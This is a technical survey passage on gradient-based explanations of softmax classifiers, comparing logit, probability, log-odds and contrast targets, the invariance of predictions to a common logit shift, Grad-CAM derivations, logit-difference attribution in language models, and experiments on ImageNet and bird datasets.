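Centred logits are enough to identify the model that produced them. A typical language model normalises its final hidden vector to a roughly fixed length before the output head, which places the vector on a sphere. The output head and centring are both linear, so the centred logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the model's weights. Finlayson and colleagues measured how far outputs from four models with public weights (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss) lay from each model's ellipse. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model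 that produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

For a private model, one would first have to reconstruct the ellipse by querying the interface. At September 2025 prices, the queries are estimated to cost about \$1,000 for OpenAI's small model babbage-002 and more than \$150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. This procedure recovers information only about the centred output head. No number of queries could reveal the common shift, because the shift does not affect the log-probabilities.

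### The output head and the hidden features

Predictions also don't determine the vector that all rows of an output head share, which Kadav and colleagues call "unidentifiable from prediction probabilities". *Complete or Sparse* (2026) therefore first subtracts the average row from every row, and proves that its results on what predictions determine about a softmax head depend only on the centred matrix. In the three-class model, the centred rows are the gradients in the last column of the table above.

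In a deep network, the predictions do not determine even the centred rows, because the hidden features can change along with them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* describes the wider symmetry. Replace each hidden vector $h$ by $A^{-\top}h$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, and each row $w_i$ by $A w_i + c$. The new logit, leaving the biases aside, is

$$(A w_i + c) \cdot A^{-\top} h = w_i \cdot h + c \cdot A^{-\top} h.$$

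The matrix $A$ cancels in the first term, leaving the old logit. The second term is the same for every class, so it shifts all the logits equally. Changing the hidden coordinates with $A$ therefore doesn't change the logits, their input gradients or class activation maps, and only the vector $c$ can change a saliency map. But $A$ can mix the hidden units in any invertible way, so it does matter when interpreting a single hidden unit or weight.

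The paper also proves a converse. If two softmax heads with the same number of hidden features agree on every probability, one matrix $A$ and one vector $c$ relate them, provided that the hidden vectors and the differences between weight rows each span the feature space. The numerical check described earlier tests only the easier direction, that such changes preserve the predictions. Its head doesn't meet the converse's conditions, because ten classes give only nine independent row differences, and spanning 32 hidden features takes 32. A hidden vector in that test can therefore move in 23 independent directions without changing any probability.

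VGG19 is in the same position, with 4,096 final features and 1,000 classes. Large language models usually have far more tokens than hidden features, so the converse is much more likely to apply to them.

### From exact probabilities to labels

A weighted sum of logits at an input depends only on the probabilities at that input. A gradient also depends on what happens nearby, so it matters where, and how precisely, one knows the predictions. For the three-class model, the gradient of $\log(p_1/p_2)$ at $(1, 1)$ is $(2, -1)$. The table lists the gradients at that input which a differentiable model could have while agreeing with what one knows:

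| Knowledge of the predictions | Possible gradients of $\log(p_1/p_2)$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities throughout a region around (1, 1) | (2, −1) only |
| Exact probabilities at (1, 1) and finitely many other inputs | any vector |
| Probabilities at every input, within a small tolerance | any vector |
| The predicted label at every input | any vector |

Exact probabilities throughout an open region determine the gradient of every shift-invariant quantity inside it, because a derivative at a point depends on the function's values arbitrarily close to that point. Someone without access to the network's weights can therefore estimate these gradients by querying it at nearby inputs. For example, moving from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.01, 1)$ raises $\log(p_1/p_2)$ from 1 to 1.02, so the estimated slope in $x_1$ is 2. For a network with $D$ inputs, estimating the full gradient this way takes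 $D+1$ queries, or 150,529 for a single VGG19 image.

**Exact probabilities at separate points.** Adding $-2(x_1 - 1) + 5(x_2 - 1)$ to logit 1 alone preserves the probabilities at $(1, 1)$, where the added term is zero, but changes the gradient of $\log(p_1/p_2)$ from $(2, -1)$ to $(0, 4)$. Multiplying the added term by a smooth bump, as before, also preserves the probabilities at any finite list of other inputs. Exact probabilities on a test set therefore determine no gradients, even of quantities that a common shift cannot change, such as $\log(p_1/p_2)$. If real data lie on a surface in the input space, exact probabilities on that surface determine the slopes of these quantities only along it.

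Inferring gradients from predictions at individual points requires an assumption about the model. If the logits are linear in two input features, $\log(p_1/p_2)$ has three unknown coefficients, which are determined by exact probabilities at three points that are not on one line. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) studies the reverse inference, from a gradient at one point to the function elsewhere, and finds that it also depends on the class of functions. Gradients are informative about linear functions but not about linear functions with added noise.

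**Probabilities within a tolerance.** We can measure probabilities only to finite precision, and two trained networks never agree exactly. The wave $\epsilon \sin(m x)$ that Srinivas and Fleuret add to the loss shows that approximate agreement implies little about gradients. But adding the same wave to the loss $-\log p_i$ of every class doesn't produce a valid classifier, because it multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor and they no longer sum to 1.

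Adding the wave to one logit avoids this, because softmax then normalises the result. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the first logit of the three-class model becomes

$$\tilde f_1(x) = 2x_1 + 0.001 \sin(10{,}000\, x_1).$$

No logit difference changes by more than 0.001 at any input, and no probability by more than about 0.00025. The slope of the new logit is $2 + 10\cos(10{,}000\, x_1)$, which swings between −8 and 12 each time $x_1$ increases by 0.00063. At $(1, 1)$ the changes are:

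| Quantity at (1, 1) | Original model | With the wave |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 | 0.66524 | 0.66517 |
| Slope of logit 1 in $x_1$ | 2 | −7.52 |
| Slope of $\log(p_1/p_2)$ in $x_1$ | 2 | −7.52 |
| Slope of the probability of class 1 in $x_1$ | 0.45 | −1.68 |
| Slope of the class 1 loss in $x_1$ | −0.67 | 2.52 |

Every slope has changed sign, including those of the shift-invariant quantities, although the two models' probabilities agree to three decimal places. If the wave is a function of the sum of all $D$ inputs, each partial derivative can change by $m\epsilon$, so the total absolute change can reach $m\epsilon D$, which grows with the number of inputs. For VGG19 that is about 1.5 million, while the logit changes by no more than 0.001.

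Srinivas and Fleuret add that a confident prediction has a loss gradient close to zero, so even slight noise can dominate it. This is true of noise in the loss itself. But a wave in logit 1 is multiplied by $1 - p_1$ before it reaches the loss gradient, and confidence shrinks the rest of that gradient by the same factor. Confidence therefore doesn't increase the noise relative to the signal.

Approximate predictions determine gradients approximately if one can also bound how sharply the model bends. Suppose that two models' values of $\log(p_1/p_2)$ differ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, and that the second derivative of this difference along some direction never exceeds $B$ in size. A Taylor expansion over a step $s$ shows that their slopes in that direction differ by at most $2\epsilon/s + Bs/2$, and the best choice of $s$ gives $2\sqrt{\epsilon B}$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $B = 1$,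 the slopes agree to within about 0.06. The wave's slope can be much larger because its second derivative reaches 100,000. Approximate predictions alone don't bound the second derivative.

When predictions are matched only to within a tolerance, even the logit differences can be uncertain if a class is very unlikely. Suppose one two-class model gives the second class a probability of one in a million, and another gives it one in a billion. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 0.000006, yet their logit differences are 6.9 apart. For small logit changes, the divergence is about half the variance of the changes across the classes, with each class weighted by its probability. This follows from two results. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) derives the second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the logits, and Ruiz Luyten and van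 der Schaar show that the same matrix computes a variance. An equal change to every logit has no variance and so produces no divergence, and a small change to a rare class's logit produces very little.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar hidden representations. It also reports dissimilar representations in classifiers that perform similarly well on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. It then constructs a stricter distance between predictions and proves that models close under this distance have similar representations, up to a linear change of coordinates.

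**Labels only.** The labels at all inputs determine the decision regions, the sets of inputs that the model assigns to each class, but very little else. Multiplying all the logits by 3 changes no label, but it raises the probability of class 1 at $(1, 1)$ from 0.665 to 0.950. The multiplier can also vary with the input, as long as it stays positive. The factor $e^{-2(x_1 - 1) + 5(x_2 - 1)}$ equals 1 at $(1, 1)$ and preserves every label, but it changes the gradient of $\log(p_1/p_2)$ at that input to $(0, 4)$.

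Labels do constrain gradients on the boundary between two decision regions. Classes 1 and 2 meet along the line $x_2 = 2x_1$ for positive inputs. The difference $f_1 - f_2$ is zero on that line and positive on the class 1 side, so its gradient there is either zero or perpendicular to the line, in the direction of $(2, -1)$. The labels do not determine the gradient's length.

### Exact and approximate freedom

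Srinivas and Fleuret conclude from the wave that loss gradients are "also unreliable". That is true of two models that agree only approximately, but it is a different problem from the one a common shift causes for logit gradients. The shift changes no predictions, so no number of queries, however precise, can detect it, and it affects only quantities that are not shift invariant. The wave changes the predictions very slightly, so sufficiently precise queries would reveal it, but it affects every output that one might differentiate.

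Someone with access to a network's weights can compute its probabilities exactly in any region, so the network's predictions determine the gradient of each probability. That gradient is a slope over an infinitesimal step, and it may not describe the response to a change of realistic size. The logit gradient is equally easy to compute from the weights, but another network with identical predictions can have a different one.

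Averaging gradients over nearby inputs reduces the effect of the wave but not that of the common shift $-2x_1 + 5x_2$. The average slope of $\tilde f_1$ between $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 1.01$ is within 0.2 of 2, because the wave changes $\tilde f_1$ by at most 0.002 over that step. With the common shift, the gradient of logit 1 is $(0, 5)$ at every input, so averaging doesn't change it.

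## Explaining a logit, a probability or a difference between classes

A gradient explanation of why a model chose class $i$ requires a single number to differentiate. The common choices are the logit, the centred logit, the probability, the log-probability, the log-odds and the difference from the logit of one other class. Only the first changes when the same amount is added to every logit. The predicted probabilities determine the other five, but their gradients still differ because each compares class $i$ with the other classes differently.

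### Six targets and their gradients

The gradients of the five shift-invariant targets all have the form

$$\nabla f_i - \sum_j a_j \nabla f_j,$$

with an extra factor of $p_i$ for the probability. The weights $a_j$ are never negative and sum to 1, so a shift $g$ adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and subtracts it again in the second.

The logit has no second term, so its gradient shows which inputs raise the raw score of class $i$, regardless of their effect on the other scores.

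The centred logit compares class $i$ with the average of all $K$ classes, each given weight $1/K$. For a photograph of a dog, an ImageNet classifier's centred logit gives the teapot class the same weight as another breed of dog.

The log-probability uses the model's own probabilities as weights, $a_j = p_j$. Its gradient is the negative of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for label $i$, so it shows which input changes would lower that loss. Multiplying it by $p_i$ gives the gradient of the probability itself.

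The log-odds are the logarithm of $p_i/(1 - p_i)$. The softmax denominators cancel in this ratio, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = f_i - \log \sum_{j \neq i} e^{f_j}.$$

Differentiating the log-odds of class $i$ gives weights $a_j = p_j/(1-p_i)$ for the other classes and zero for class $i$. These weights are the probabilities of the other classes given that class $i$ is wrong, so the gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of class $i$'s logit minus the average of the other logit gradients, weighted by these probabilities. In the three-class model at $(1, 1)$, the weights for class 1 are 0.731 on class 2 and 0.269 on class 3, and the gradient is $(2, 0) - 0.731\,(0, 1) - 0.269\,(0, 0) = (2, -0.731)$.

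A contrast puts all the weight on one named class, and its gradient shows which inputs favour class $i$ over that class. The table gives all six gradients for class 1, before and after adding the shift $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ to every logit:

| Target | Gradient | Compares class $i$ with | Value at (1, 1) | After the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\nabla f_i$ | nothing | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Centred logit | $\nabla f_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \nabla f_j$ | the average class | (1.33, −0.33) | unchanged |
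| Probability | $p_i\big(\nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j\big)$ | all classes, by probability | (0.445, −0.163) | unchanged |
| Log-probability | $\nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$ | all classes, by probability | (0.670, −0.245) | unchanged |
| Log-odds | $\nabla f_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{1-p_i} \nabla f_j$ | its rivals, by probability | (2, −0.731) | unchanged |
| Contrast with class 2 | $\nabla f_1 - \nabla f_2$ | class 2 | (2, −1) | unchanged |

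The contrast with class 3 is $(2, 0)$, the same as the original logit gradient, because logit 3 happens to be zero everywhere in the original model. The shift leaves this contrast unchanged but changes the logit gradient to $(0, 5)$.

In their review of contrastive explanations, Eriksson and colleagues compare three ways of subtracting the other classes. Their "weighted" contrast is the gradient of the log-odds. The "max" contrast subtracts only the strongest other class, so it changes abruptly when a different class becomes the strongest. The "mean" contrast subtracts the average of the other classes' gradients, so it is a multiple of the centred logit's gradient, here $(2, -0.5)$.

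The review gives the mean contrast as a sum over the other classes, without dividing by their number. This version would not be shift invariant, because its weights sum to $2 - K$ instead of zero. In the three-class model it gives $(2, -1)$ before the shift and $(4, -6)$ after it.

### Probability, log-probability and log-odds

The log-probability and the log-odds are both increasing functions of the probability. By the chain rule, their gradients are therefore positive multiples of its gradient at any one input. Writing $o_i$ for the log-odds,

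$$\nabla p_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla o_i, \qquad \nabla \log p_i = (1-p_i)\,\nabla o_i.$$

At $(1, 1)$ the factors are 0.223 for the probability, 0.335 for the log-probability and 1 for the log-odds. Multiplying $(2, -0.731)$ by the first two factors gives the other two rows of the table.

A heat map is usually scaled so that its largest value is 1, which removes any factor that is the same for every pixel. At a single input, the three targets therefore give identical scaled gradient maps, apart from rounding. The same is true of Grad-CAM maps, because multiplying the gradients by a positive number multiplies the whole map by that number, even after ReLU.

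Lerma and Lucas drew heat maps from a VGG19 network with the logit, the probability and the log-probability as targets. For Grad-CAM and a close variant, the maps for the probability and the log-probability were almost indistinguishable. For RSI Grad-CAM, which accumulates gradients along a path of interpolated images, the two maps differed. The chain rule predicts these results, which Lerma and Lucas reported from preliminary tests.

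The factors vary from input to input, so a method that adds up gradients from several inputs gives a different weight to each of them depending on the target. Suppose we apply Integrated Gradients to the three-class model at $(4, 4)$, with the baseline $(0, 0)$. The logits are 8, 4 and 0, and the probability of class 1 is 0.982. The attributions are:

| Target | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Size of $x_2$ relative to $x_1$ |
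|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.033 | −0.385 | 37% |
| Log-probability | 1.667 | −0.586 | 35% |
| Log-odds | 8.000 | −3.325 | 42% |

Along this path, the gradient of the log-odds changes from $(2, -0.5)$ to $(2, -0.982)$ because class 2 becomes the main alternative to class 1. Integrating this gradient weights every point on the path equally. Integrating the gradient of the probability weights each point by $p_1(1 - p_1)$, which is 0.222 at the baseline and 0.018 at the end, so the result mostly reflects the early part of the path, where $x_2$ mattered less. The same difference arises in methods that average gradients over many noisy copies of an image.

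### The case against probabilities: saturation

The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ also causes saturation, the best-known argument for explaining logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* gives an extreme example. The image classifier ResNet-18 classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. A Grad-CAM map of the logit highlighted the animal, while a map of the probability was empty.

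By the chain rule, though, the probability gradient for the axolotl is the log-odds gradient multiplied by a number below $10^{-15}$. The two gradients have the same direction, so in exact arithmetic, normalising the map would restore it. The empty map is therefore probably due in part to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, any probability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 is stored as exactly 1. The computed factor $1 - p_i$ is then zero, so the term containing the axolotl's own logit gradient disappears, and rescaling the minute terms left from the other classes would not recover the right map.

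Explaining the log-probability does not help here, because its gradient still contains the factor $1 - p_i$, which approaches zero when the class is nearly certain. It drops only the factor $p_i$, which matters when the class is very unlikely. The gradient of the log-odds contains neither factor. When the log-odds for the axolotl are computed directly from the logits with the formula above, they exceed 34.5 and their gradient is of ordinary size.

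Contrasts also avoid saturation. At $(4, 4)$ in the three-class model, the probability gradient has shrunk to $(0.036, -0.018)$, while the log-odds gradient is $(2, -0.982)$ and the gradient of the contrast with class 2 is still $(2, -1)$.

A third remedy is to integrate the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input. The Integrated Gradients attributions for the probability at $(4, 4)$ sum to 0.648, the full rise in probability from the baseline, even though the gradient at $(4, 4)$ is tiny. For this reason, Lerma and Lucas recommend using probabilities with path methods. For methods such as Grad-CAM that use the gradient at a single input, they suggest that logits may work better.

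That recommendation compares only logits, probabilities and log-probabilities. The log-odds neither saturate nor change under a common shift, so saturation alone is a reason to prefer the log-odds to the probability, but not the logit to the log-odds. The DeepLIFT paper's argument that explaining logits keeps scores comparable across inputs also gives no reason to prefer the logit to the log-odds, because its example uses a sigmoid, whose logit is exactly the log-odds.

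The log-odds have a weakness on inputs like the axolotl. The other classes share a total probability below $10^{-15}$, and the log-odds gradient depends on how this tiny amount is divided among them. When a class is very unlikely, two models can make nearly identical predictions but have different logit differences, so models that behave alike might give noticeably different log-odds maps for a very confident prediction. This lack of precision would affect the logit too, and the logit also has the problem of the common shift, which the log-odds avoid.

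### Is the logit the model's real output?

One argument for explaining the logit does not depend on saturation. Softmax has no learned weights, so on this view the network's computation ends with the logits, the probabilities are only a convenient way to display them, and an explanation of the network should explain the logits.

Lerma and Lucas reply that anyone who takes this view consistently would have to train the network on the logits, with a target value for each one. In practice the usual loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities. For an example with correct class $y$, its gradient is

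$$\nabla L = -\frac{1}{p_y}\nabla p_y.$$

One can compute the effect of an input on the loss from the gradient of one probability, but using logits requires the gradients of all $K$.

They argue that the probability gradients therefore best capture the influence of an input on the class. They also say that probability maps make it "less likely" that equally well trained networks give radically different maps. This understates their result, because two networks that give the same probabilities throughout a region have identical probability gradients there.

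Whatever loss it was trained with, the network computes one particular set of logits, and $(2, 0)$ correctly describes one of them. But that description is hard to link to anything the classifier does, because the label and the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Raising all the logits by the same amount changes neither. If another part of the system used the raw logit, for example by rejecting any image whose largest logit falls below a threshold, the logit's gradient would explain that part's behaviour.

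The disagreement matters for *implementation invariance*, an axiom behind Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues required an attribution method to give the same attributions for any two networks that have equal outputs for all inputs, even if the networks compute those outputs differently. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it uses only the gradients of the function being explained.

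Whether Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance for a classifier depends on which numbers count as the classifier's outputs. With the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$, the attributions for logit 1 are $(2, 0)$ in the original three-class model and $(0, 5)$ in the shifted one. The attributions for the probability of class 1 are $(0.481, -0.149)$ in both. If the outputs are the probabilities, the models are equivalent and the logit attributions violate the axiom. If the outputs are the logits, the models are not equivalent and the axiom doesn't apply.

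Lerma and Lucas conclude that Integrated Gradients must use probabilities to remain what they call "model-agnostic". But the axiom allows any target that can be computed from the probabilities, including log-odds and contrasts between classes. It cannot settle whether the logit is the real output, because one has to answer that question before applying the axiom.

### What a Grad-CAM map of a probability contains

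*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that a Grad-CAM map of a probability is a weighted sum of differences between Grad-CAM maps of logits. The derivation starts from the derivatives of softmax,

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial f_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial f_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (j \neq i).$$

Let $A^k$ be the feature maps to which Grad-CAM applies. The chain rule gives

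$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial A^k} = p_i(1-p_i)\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial A^k} - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial A^k}.$$

Because the probabilities sum to 1, we can replace $1 - p_i$ by $\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$ and collect the terms:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial A^k} = p_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j \left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial A^k} - \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial A^k}\right).$$

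Grad-CAM averages each derivative over the positions in the map, multiplies the average by $A^k$ and adds up the results over $k$. These operations are all linear, so they carry over to each term separately. If $E_i$ is the map for logit $i$ before ReLU, the map for the probability is

$$E_i^{\text{prob}} = p_i \sum_{j \neq i} p_j\,(E_i - E_j).$$

One intermediate line of the printed proof has the two derivatives in the wrong order, but the final formula is right. The formula also holds for HiResCAM and any other method that is linear in the gradients.

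A common shift adds the same map to every $E_j$. Taking differences between classes removes this map, along with regions that support several classes. In the paper's photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, ResNet-18's logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the probability map does not. This is because the formula for the probability map subtracts the map of each rival class, with a substantial weight if that rival has a substantial probability.

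The subtraction has to come before ReLU. Suppose the logit map for one class has the values 3 and −1 in two cells, and the map for its rival has 1 and −4. The differences are 2 and 3, so the second cell gives stronger evidence for the first class over the rival. Applying ReLU to each map first would give 3 and 0 for the first class and 1 and 0 for the rival. The differences would then be 2 and 0, which loses the evidence in the second cell.

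To avoid saturation, the paper proposes a target called ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class), which adds the logit to the log-probability:

$$U_i = f_i + \log p_i, \qquad E_i^{\text{ReST}} = E_i + \sum_{j \neq i} p_j\,(E_i - E_j).$$

The extra $E_i$ keeps the map from vanishing, so the axolotl reappears. It also makes the map depend on the common shift again, because the weights on the logits now sum to 1. In the three-class model, the gradient of ReST for class 1 is $(2.670, -0.245)$ before the shift and $(0.670, 4.755)$ after it, so $x_2$ changes from the less important input to the more important one.

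When the model is nearly certain, the sum in the formula disappears and ReST is just the logit map. It therefore relies on the undetermined part of the logits most heavily in the cases it was designed for. Dividing the probability map by $p_i(1 - p_i)$ instead gives the log-odds map,

$$E_i^{\text{odds}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{1-p_i}\,(E_i - E_j),$$

whose weights always sum to 1, so it cannot vanish just because the model is confident, and a common shift leaves it unchanged.

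Researchers have also used probability targets with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of Grad-CAM adaptations for transformers, describes a variant named Softmax-GradCAM. This variant applies softmax to the image's scores for several text queries and differentiates the result, so the map for one query also depends on the other queries.

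Shift-invariant targets have a drawback in CLIP, where the "classes" are whatever queries the user types. Adding a query changes the probabilities, and therefore the map, for every other query. A map of a query's raw score would stay the same, but it would not compare that query with the others.

### Logit differences in language models

A language model's classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and its output head has one row per token, called the token's unembedding vector. Each component of a transformer, such as an attention head, adds a vector to a running sum called the residual stream, which the output head takes as input. If we hold the final normalisation fixed, a component's contribution to a token's logit is the dot product of the component's vector with the token's unembedding vector. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

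Suppose an attention head raises the logit of every token by 3. Direct logit attribution assigns the head a contribution of 3 to each token's logit, but removing the head's direct contribution would not change any prediction.

The usual remedy is to explain a logit difference, which compares the token's logit with that of one other specified token. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) does this on the grounds that only differences between logits are meaningful under softmax, and projects the residual stream onto the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, shows that the training loss for token $b$ minus the loss for token $a$ is exactly $f_a - f_b$.

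A standard test sentence is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". The difference between the logits of "Alice" and "Bob" isolates what makes the model choose the right name. A component that raises the logits of all names equally contributes nothing to this difference, even though the model would be much less likely to answer "Alice" without it. The log-odds of "Alice" against all other tokens would include that component. Both quantities are valid to explain, but readers of a circuit diagram need to know which one it depicts.

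The same idea applies to sets of words when many words could be the answer. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the components that distinguish living from non-living things. It measures the average logit of a set of animate words minus the average logit of a set of inanimate ones, so the weights on the logits sum to zero. The study also tried the difference in average probability but rejected it because the values were numerically compressed.

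*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports a probability difference as well as a logit difference, for tasks where unnormalised logits can mislead. This problem is separate from the common shift, which changes neither measure. For example, two tokens with probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $7 \times 10^{-9}$ have a logit difference of about 5, but the model will almost never produce either of them. Their probability difference is close to zero, which correctly reflects how little the comparison has to do with the model's prediction.

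Instead of naming a second token, one can centre the logits. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract the average unembedding vector from the target token's before tracing a prediction back through the model, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. They apply the same reasoning to attention scores, which also pass through softmax. They measure how strongly a component affects an attention head by the standard deviation of its contributions across the input positions, since adding the same amount at every position would not change the head's attention.

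After centring, a component's credit only roughly measures how much the component raises the token's probability, though Chen and colleagues say that it measures this. Suppose a component changes the three-class model's logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 3 and −3. The mean logit stays at 1, so the centred logit of class 1 rises from 1 to 2, but its probability falls from 0.665 to 0.499 because the component raises the main competitor's logit even more. The centred logit is shift invariant, but it gives an improbable token as much weight as the main competitor.

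Centring is also useful when no token is being explained. To detect instability, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) tracks how far a model's logits move between consecutive reasoning steps. It first projects out the direction in which all logits rise together, which is the same as subtracting their mean. Otherwise, a shift common to all logits would look like instability even if the predictions were identical.

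*DeltaTrace* (2026) explains changes of any size in a log-probability. The gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to a token's logit is minus that token's probability, plus 1 if the token is $y$. It gives the exact change in $\log p_y$ only for infinitesimal logit changes. DeltaTrace replaces each probability in the gradient with the logarithmic mean of its values before and after the change, divided by the sum of these means over all tokens. The logarithmic mean is the change in the probability divided by the change in its logarithm. The resulting slopes sum to zero, so they are shift invariant, and multiplying them by the logit changes and adding the products gives the exact change in log-probability.

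For the three-class model, moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ raises the log-probability of class 1 by 0.691. The slopes for the three logits are 0.496, −0.301 and −0.195, and the logits change by 2, 1 and 0, so $x_1$ contributes 0.992 and $x_2$ contributes −0.301. Integrated Gradients gives the same contributions to the log-probability to three decimal places, but it requires gradients at many points along the path.

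Some research still explains raw logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* passes the target token's unembedding vector backwards through the model, so adding the same vector to every row of the output head would change its attribution scores but not the model's predictions. Its faithfulness tests blank out the highest-scoring input tokens and measure the drop in the correct token's *probability*, whereas the scores explain its logit. The method could remove the dependence on the added vector by starting from the difference between two unembedding vectors. This would take no extra computation, because the backward pass is linear in the starting vector when the model's activations and attention patterns are held fixed.

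*ADAG* (2026), which automatically describes the circuits behind a prediction, traces back from the sum of the $k$ largest logits. A common shift $g$ changes this sum by $kg$, which is $k$ times as much as it changes any single logit. Users of *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for finding such circuits, can trace back from any function of the logits, including the difference between two of them. By default, the library uses the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.

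## Experiments comparing logit and probability explanations

Formulas show how logit and probability explanations differ, but experiments are needed to measure how much the difference matters in trained networks. Wang and Wang ran such experiments in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), and Eriksson and colleagues later repeated some of them. Both papers compare logit explanations with the weighted contrast, which is the gradient of the log-odds.

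### Nudging images along a gradient

Wang and Wang used nine convolutional networks and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image they computed an explanation of the correct class, then raised or lowered every pixel in 1, 2 or 10 steps, according to the sign of the explanation at that pixel. No pixel changed by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image. If an explanation identifies what favours a class, these changes should make the network favour that class more.

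The experiments compared four explanations: the logit gradient and the mean, max and weighted contrasts. The weighted and max contrasts raised the probability of the correct class and the network's accuracy, while the logit gradient and the mean contrast mainly raised the logit. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern, with small numerical differences that they attributed to newer pretrained weights.

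Much of this follows from calculus. If each pixel can change by at most a small fixed amount, the way to raise a function the most is to change every pixel by that amount in the direction given by the sign of the function's gradient. The weighted contrast has the same signs as the probability gradient, so it gives the best small step for raising the probability, as the logit gradient does for the logit.

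In the three-class model at $(1, 1)$, a step of 0.1 along the signs of the logit gradient $(2, 0)$ leads to $(1.1, 1)$ and raises the probability of class 1 from 0.665 to 0.708. The same step along the signs of the weighted contrast $(2, -0.731)$ leads to $(1.1, 0.9)$ and raises it to 0.723. Adding $-2x_1 + 5x_2$ to every logit changes the logit gradient to $(0, 5)$. A step along its signs raises logit 1 from 5 to 5.5 but lowers the probability from 0.665 to 0.649.

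A common shift cannot change the mean contrast that Wang and Wang used, but the mean contrast still behaved like the logit gradient. The common shift is therefore probably not the main reason the logit gradient did badly in these nine networks. A more likely reason is that neither explanation gives extra weight to the few classes that compete with the correct one.

### Keeping only part of the image

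The other experiment tests heat maps from a VGG-16 network. Wang and Wang fine-tuned it on five datasets, one each of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, all with many similar classes. Eriksson and colleagues repeated only the part on CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Both groups used only images for which the network gave its second most likely class a probability above 0.1.

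For each image they computed a Grad-CAM map without the final ReLU, so that it had positive and negative regions. They kept one kind of region and blurred the rest, then measured how the network divided its probability between its top two classes:

$$\bar p_1 = \frac{e^{f_1}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2}}, \qquad \bar p_2 = 1 - \bar p_1,$$

where classes 1 and 2 are the network's first and second choices for the original image. Keeping the positive regions for a class should raise its share, and keeping the negative regions should lower it. On the unaltered bird photographs the average shares were about 0.71 and 0.29. The table gives the shares after blurring in the 2022 paper and the 2025 reproduction:

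| Class explained | Regions kept | Logit map, 2022 | Logit map, 2025 | Weighted map, 2022 | Weighted map, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | positive | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.845 | 0.858 |
| First choice | negative | 0.440 | 0.428 | 0.248 | 0.271 |
| Second choice | positive | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Second choice | negative | 0.418 | 0.402 | 0.137 | 0.199 |

The gap is largest for the second choice. In the reproduction, keeping the positive regions of its logit map raised its share from 0.288 to 0.461, while keeping those of the weighted map raised it to 0.759. Keeping the negative regions of the logit map should have lowered the share but raised it to 0.402, and in the 2022 results it raised the share slightly more than keeping the positive regions did. The sign of the logit map was therefore almost no help in identifying which parts of a bird favoured the second species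 over the first.

The heat maps suggest why. The logit maps for the two species differed mainly in intensity, because both species' logits depended on the bird. The weighted maps were almost complementary. For one photograph from the 2022 paper, the network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221. Blurring the regions that were negative in the albatross's logit map reduced the albatross's probability to below 0.05, but blurring those that were negative in its weighted map raised it to 0.835.

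The logit maps did worst on the bird dataset. For the second choice on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, keeping the positive regions of the logit map raised the share from 0.286 to 0.669, while keeping those of the weighted map raised it to 0.888. The weighted map did better in every comparison that Wang and Wang report for VGG-16, across five datasets, two explanation methods and three ways of filling in the removed pixels.

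The restriction to uncertain predictions matters more. Eriksson and colleagues also tested the bird photographs for which the network's second choice had a probability below 0.1. The first choice's average share was 0.985 at the start, 0.981 with the positive regions of the logit map, and 0.979 with those of the weighted map. With the negative regions, the shares still differed somewhat, at 0.442 for the logit map and 0.351 for the weighted map. When the network is sure of its answer, the two maps mark nearly the same supporting regions.

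Eriksson and colleagues suggest two reasons. When no competing class stands out, the maps of the many improbable classes tend to cancel in the weighted sum. Larger logits also tend to have larger gradients, so a dominant class's gradient can be three or four times the size of the others.

The max contrast compares a class only with its strongest rival, so its maps for the top two classes are exact opposites and the second map adds no information. In one bird photograph, the bird's head supported both the model's first and third choices, and only the weighted map showed that it supported the third more.

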